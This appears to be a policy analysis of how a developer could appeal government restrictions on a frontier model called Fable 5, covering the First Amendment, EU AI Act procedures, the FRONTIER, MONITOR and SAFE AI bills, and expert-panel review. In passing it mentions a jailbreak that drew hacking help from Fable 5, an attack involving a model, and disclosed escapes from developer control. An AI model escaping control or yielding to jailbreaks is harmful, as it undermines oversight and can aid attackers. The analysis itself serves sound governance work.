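On the public evidence, "licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and early July. Whether the term still applies is less clear, because officials may have approved later models in private. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that it does, describing a proposed licensing law as formalizing the administration's current approach. The paper also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If a developer refused a review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence against the licensing argument, but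 no developer is publicly known to have tried.

### The First Amendment

A developer might also argue that restricting a model violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes Ball's view that the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI may all be protected expression, and that it matters that the technology is a large *language* model. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that controlling how people use a model means controlling their expression, because users write the prompts and read the answers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a precedent from export law, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, whose export the government was then restricting.

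Mowshowitz replies that the government already regulates many things that resemble speech as much as AI models do. He also predicts that if courts stopped officials from controlling how people use models, the government would try to stop companies from training them at all.

Some restrictions could be lawful even with this protection. Courts often uphold a law that affects speech if it serves an important purpose unrelated to the message and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would have banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, accepting Congress's concern about data collection. An order against hacking assistance would probably be easier to defend in court than one against a model's political answers. A worldwide shutdown over one jailbreak would be harder to defend than an order to filter dangerous requests.

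### How a developer can object in the European Union

The EU AI Act gives a developer a formal way to object to the classification of its model:

1. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission.
2. With its notification, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that this model is an exception because of its specific characteristics.
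3. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.
5. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months.
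6. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months.

The developer has to prove its case, and only an unusual model is likely to qualify. For example, a company might show that an expensive training run failed and produced a model far behind the leaders. Anthropic could not plausibly have made that argument about Fable 5.

It is unclear whether any developer has tried to rebut the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not developers' arguments or its replies. Developers can request a reassessment if the Commission designated their model, but the Act does not clearly extend this right to models that were classified because they crossed the compute threshold. Those models might keep their classification long after better ones have overtaken them.

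The European procedure determines which rules apply to a model, and a developer can keep selling the model while contesting the classification. A six-month wait for reassessment is therefore tolerable, although it would be far too long during a shutdown. If the Commission wants to restrict a model, it must give exact grounds and explain how the developer can challenge the decision. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards, but it must still give its reasons in writing.

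A Commission decision stays in force while a developer challenges it in court, unless a judge suspends it. A full judgment often takes more than a year, and by then most frontier models are out of date.

### The bills in Congress

As of December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

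| Bill | What triggers action | Who decides | Possible consequences | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10^26 operations | The Commerce Secretary; private verifiers assess the largest developers | Suspension or limits, including on internal use | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court |
| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | The new regulator, with private verifiers | No release without approval | Ordinary court review, unless the bill changes it |
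| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company | Government evaluators inside the company, and the Commerce Secretary | A blocked release, an emergency halt or limits on how fast abilities grow | Ordinary court review, unless the bill changes it |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make government approval a legal condition of release. That is the most burdensome of the three for an ordinary launch, but a developer would at least get a formal decision it could challenge.

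The SAFE AI Act, from three members of the House, including one Republican, would give officials the broadest control. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so it could cover models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Officials could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

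A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act from Representative Nate Moran, would require reports about models above a capability threshold. Mowshowitz calls such a threshold tricky but in theory great. It avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it would cover a small model with dangerous abilities. However, someone would have to measure those abilities, so disputes over test scores could decide who has to report. Wrongly requiring a developer to report would harm it much less than blocking a launch, so a simple appeal might be enough.

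### How the FRONTIER Act would have handled Fable 5

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed appeal procedure. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to committee on July 23 with six sponsors from both parties. On November 19, Targeted News Service carried Representative Lori Trahan's announcement of a summary of her revised version. The full text was to follow. The revised version may not include the July procedure, but that procedure shows how an appeal could work.

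The Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. To keep the restriction in place longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The table applies the deadlines in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to a provisional order served on June 12, the day of the Fable 5 letter.

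| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce sends Congress a copy of the order | June 15 |
| The developer applies for a hearing | June 22 |
| Commerce holds the hearing and decides | July 22 |
| The provisional order expires | July 27 |
| A final order issued that day expires, unless renewed | October 25 |

The actual controls ended on June 30, but a developer that applied immediately could have waited until July 12 for Commerce's decision at a hearing. The developer could also have asked Commerce to withdraw the order. Commerce would have had 14 days to answer, so its deadline would have been June 26 at the earliest.

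Going to court would have taken even longer. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for claims that the law or the Secretary's powers are unconstitutional. A developer that accused officials of retaliation might therefore have to wait up to 45 days before a court could review the order, which is more than a third of a four-month lead over rivals.

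The bill would still have improved on what happened in June. Each order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, the timetable for complying and the conditions for lifting it. At the hearing, Commerce would have to show the developer all the information it had relied on and prove that it had adequate evidence. Commerce could also limit an order to certain users or uses, so officials could have restricted hacking requests and left the rest of Fable 5 available.

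However, the July text has several weaknesses:

- **Commerce hears the appeal.** The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.
- **Technical tests are easy to avoid.** Before a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for one. A department that published none could skip it.
- **The compute line excludes some models.** The emergency power covers only models above 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. Officials could raise the line by regulation but not lower it.
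- **Export controls might survive.** The bill would make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could argue that a letter about foreign military intelligence rests on a different ground.

The definition of catastrophic risk would also have affected Anthropic's main argument, that other models could do what the jailbreak had got Fable 5 to do. The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot would not count. Elsewhere the bill covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and help that a rival's model gives might well count as publicly available. The developer and Commerce could each find support in the text, so Congress would need to say clearly what a model should be compared with.

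### Evidence from state reports and private auditors

Whoever hears an appeal will need evidence other than what the two sides prepare for the dispute. Reports and audits required by state laws could supply some of it. Frontier developers must report serious incidents to California within 15 days, and California can pass those reports to the federal government. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, large frontier developers will have to report serious incidents to that state within 72 hours. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

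These records could show whether a developer's safeguards have failed before or whether it followed its own safety plan. They are less useful for judging a new model, because an annual audit may be months old and state reports mostly cover events that have already caused severe harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June dropped the requirement of actual harm. The July FRONTIER text likewise counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, so many of the escapes OpenAI disclosed could count.

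The July text would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the July text was meant to block. None of the three current federal bills would override stronger state laws.

Private verifiers have a larger role in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills. The July FRONTIER text would require each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire one. Verifiers would need a federal licence and would have to prove they are independent of the industry. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected,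 unless it had warned of the problem. This rule would give verifiers a reason to report bad news about a customer, and perhaps to exaggerate small risks.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) questions whether a new industry of private assessors is the best choice. It suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warns that the strength of a requirement to test models before release depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. The government would need to hire many more testers, but it would need some of them anyway to check the private assessors' work.

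### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an independent regulator

An independent commission could settle these disputes, but Congress may no longer be able to protect its members from dismissal by the president. Congress has often created agencies whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a serious failing. On June 29, 2026, the day before Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, the Supreme Court ended that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

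The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains that the ruling probably also covers other commissions with powers such as issuing binding rules, bringing cases in federal court and deciding claims. An AI regulator would need most of these powers. Ben Rossen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives the example of a commission that could license large training runs or order emergency pauses. Congress could still create such a commission, but the president could dismiss its leaders at any time.

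The ruling does not threaten the basic design of the three federal bills, because they put their regulator inside the Commerce Department. It mainly removes a stronger alternative, a regulator whose leaders the president cannot freely fire. Without that protection, leaders who refused to favour a developer at the president's request could lose their jobs.

The ruling allows for independent advice. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that the Court said Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress could therefore have its own testing body, like its audit office, to examine a disputed model and report its findings. That body could not order a model off the market, but it could make it harder for officials to misrepresent the evidence.

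Ball proposes a similar division of labour, in which elected officials would decide how safe models must be and private technical bodies, supervised by the government, would determine whether a model meets that standard. The two questions overlap, since choosing a test involves deciding which dangers matter. But whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws as Fable 5 is mostly a factual question, and testers independent of both sides would be better placed to answer it.

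### Choosing an appeal procedure

**Independent auditors** already know the developer's systems, so they can start work quickly. But they are better suited to giving evidence than to deciding the dispute, because one of the parties may be their customer and they would need access to rival models to judge marginal risk.

**An expert panel** could make the comparison itself. If three experts each reach the right answer 80% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three rely on the same flawed test, the panel may be no better than one expert, so its members should be able to run their own tests on each model. The panel should also exist before a dispute begins, because security clearances take time and many specialists have financial ties to a developer.

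A time-limited order with written reasons protects the public during testing and requires officials to justify any extension. The right length depends on how quickly testers can work. A small comparison of models can reveal a very large difference in ability within days, so 45 days seems too long for a first order in a case like Fable 5.

**Judicial review** is best suited to checking whether officials had the legal power to act, followed the procedure and gave their real reasons. Judges are not well equipped to assess how serious a jailbreak is, and under the July FRONTIER text they could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Conner also wants Congress to be able to override restrictions. That might help with a long ban, but it would be too slow and political for a dispute about one test.

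Under a workable procedure, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model for up to ten days after giving written reasons. During that time, a standing panel would test the model and competing models and send its conclusions to the Secretary, the developer and Congress. The Secretary could extend the order against the panel's advice, but would have to explain why, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order immediately. The panel's findings should be advisory, because a panel that could overrule the Secretary might raise the same constitutional problem as an independent commission.

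Ten days may be too short for a biological risk, which takes longer to test than a software exploit. The Secretary could then extend the order while testing continued, if the panel agreed that the tests needed more time. Congress would also have to apply the same procedure to export-control letters, or officials could avoid the panel by choosing a different law.
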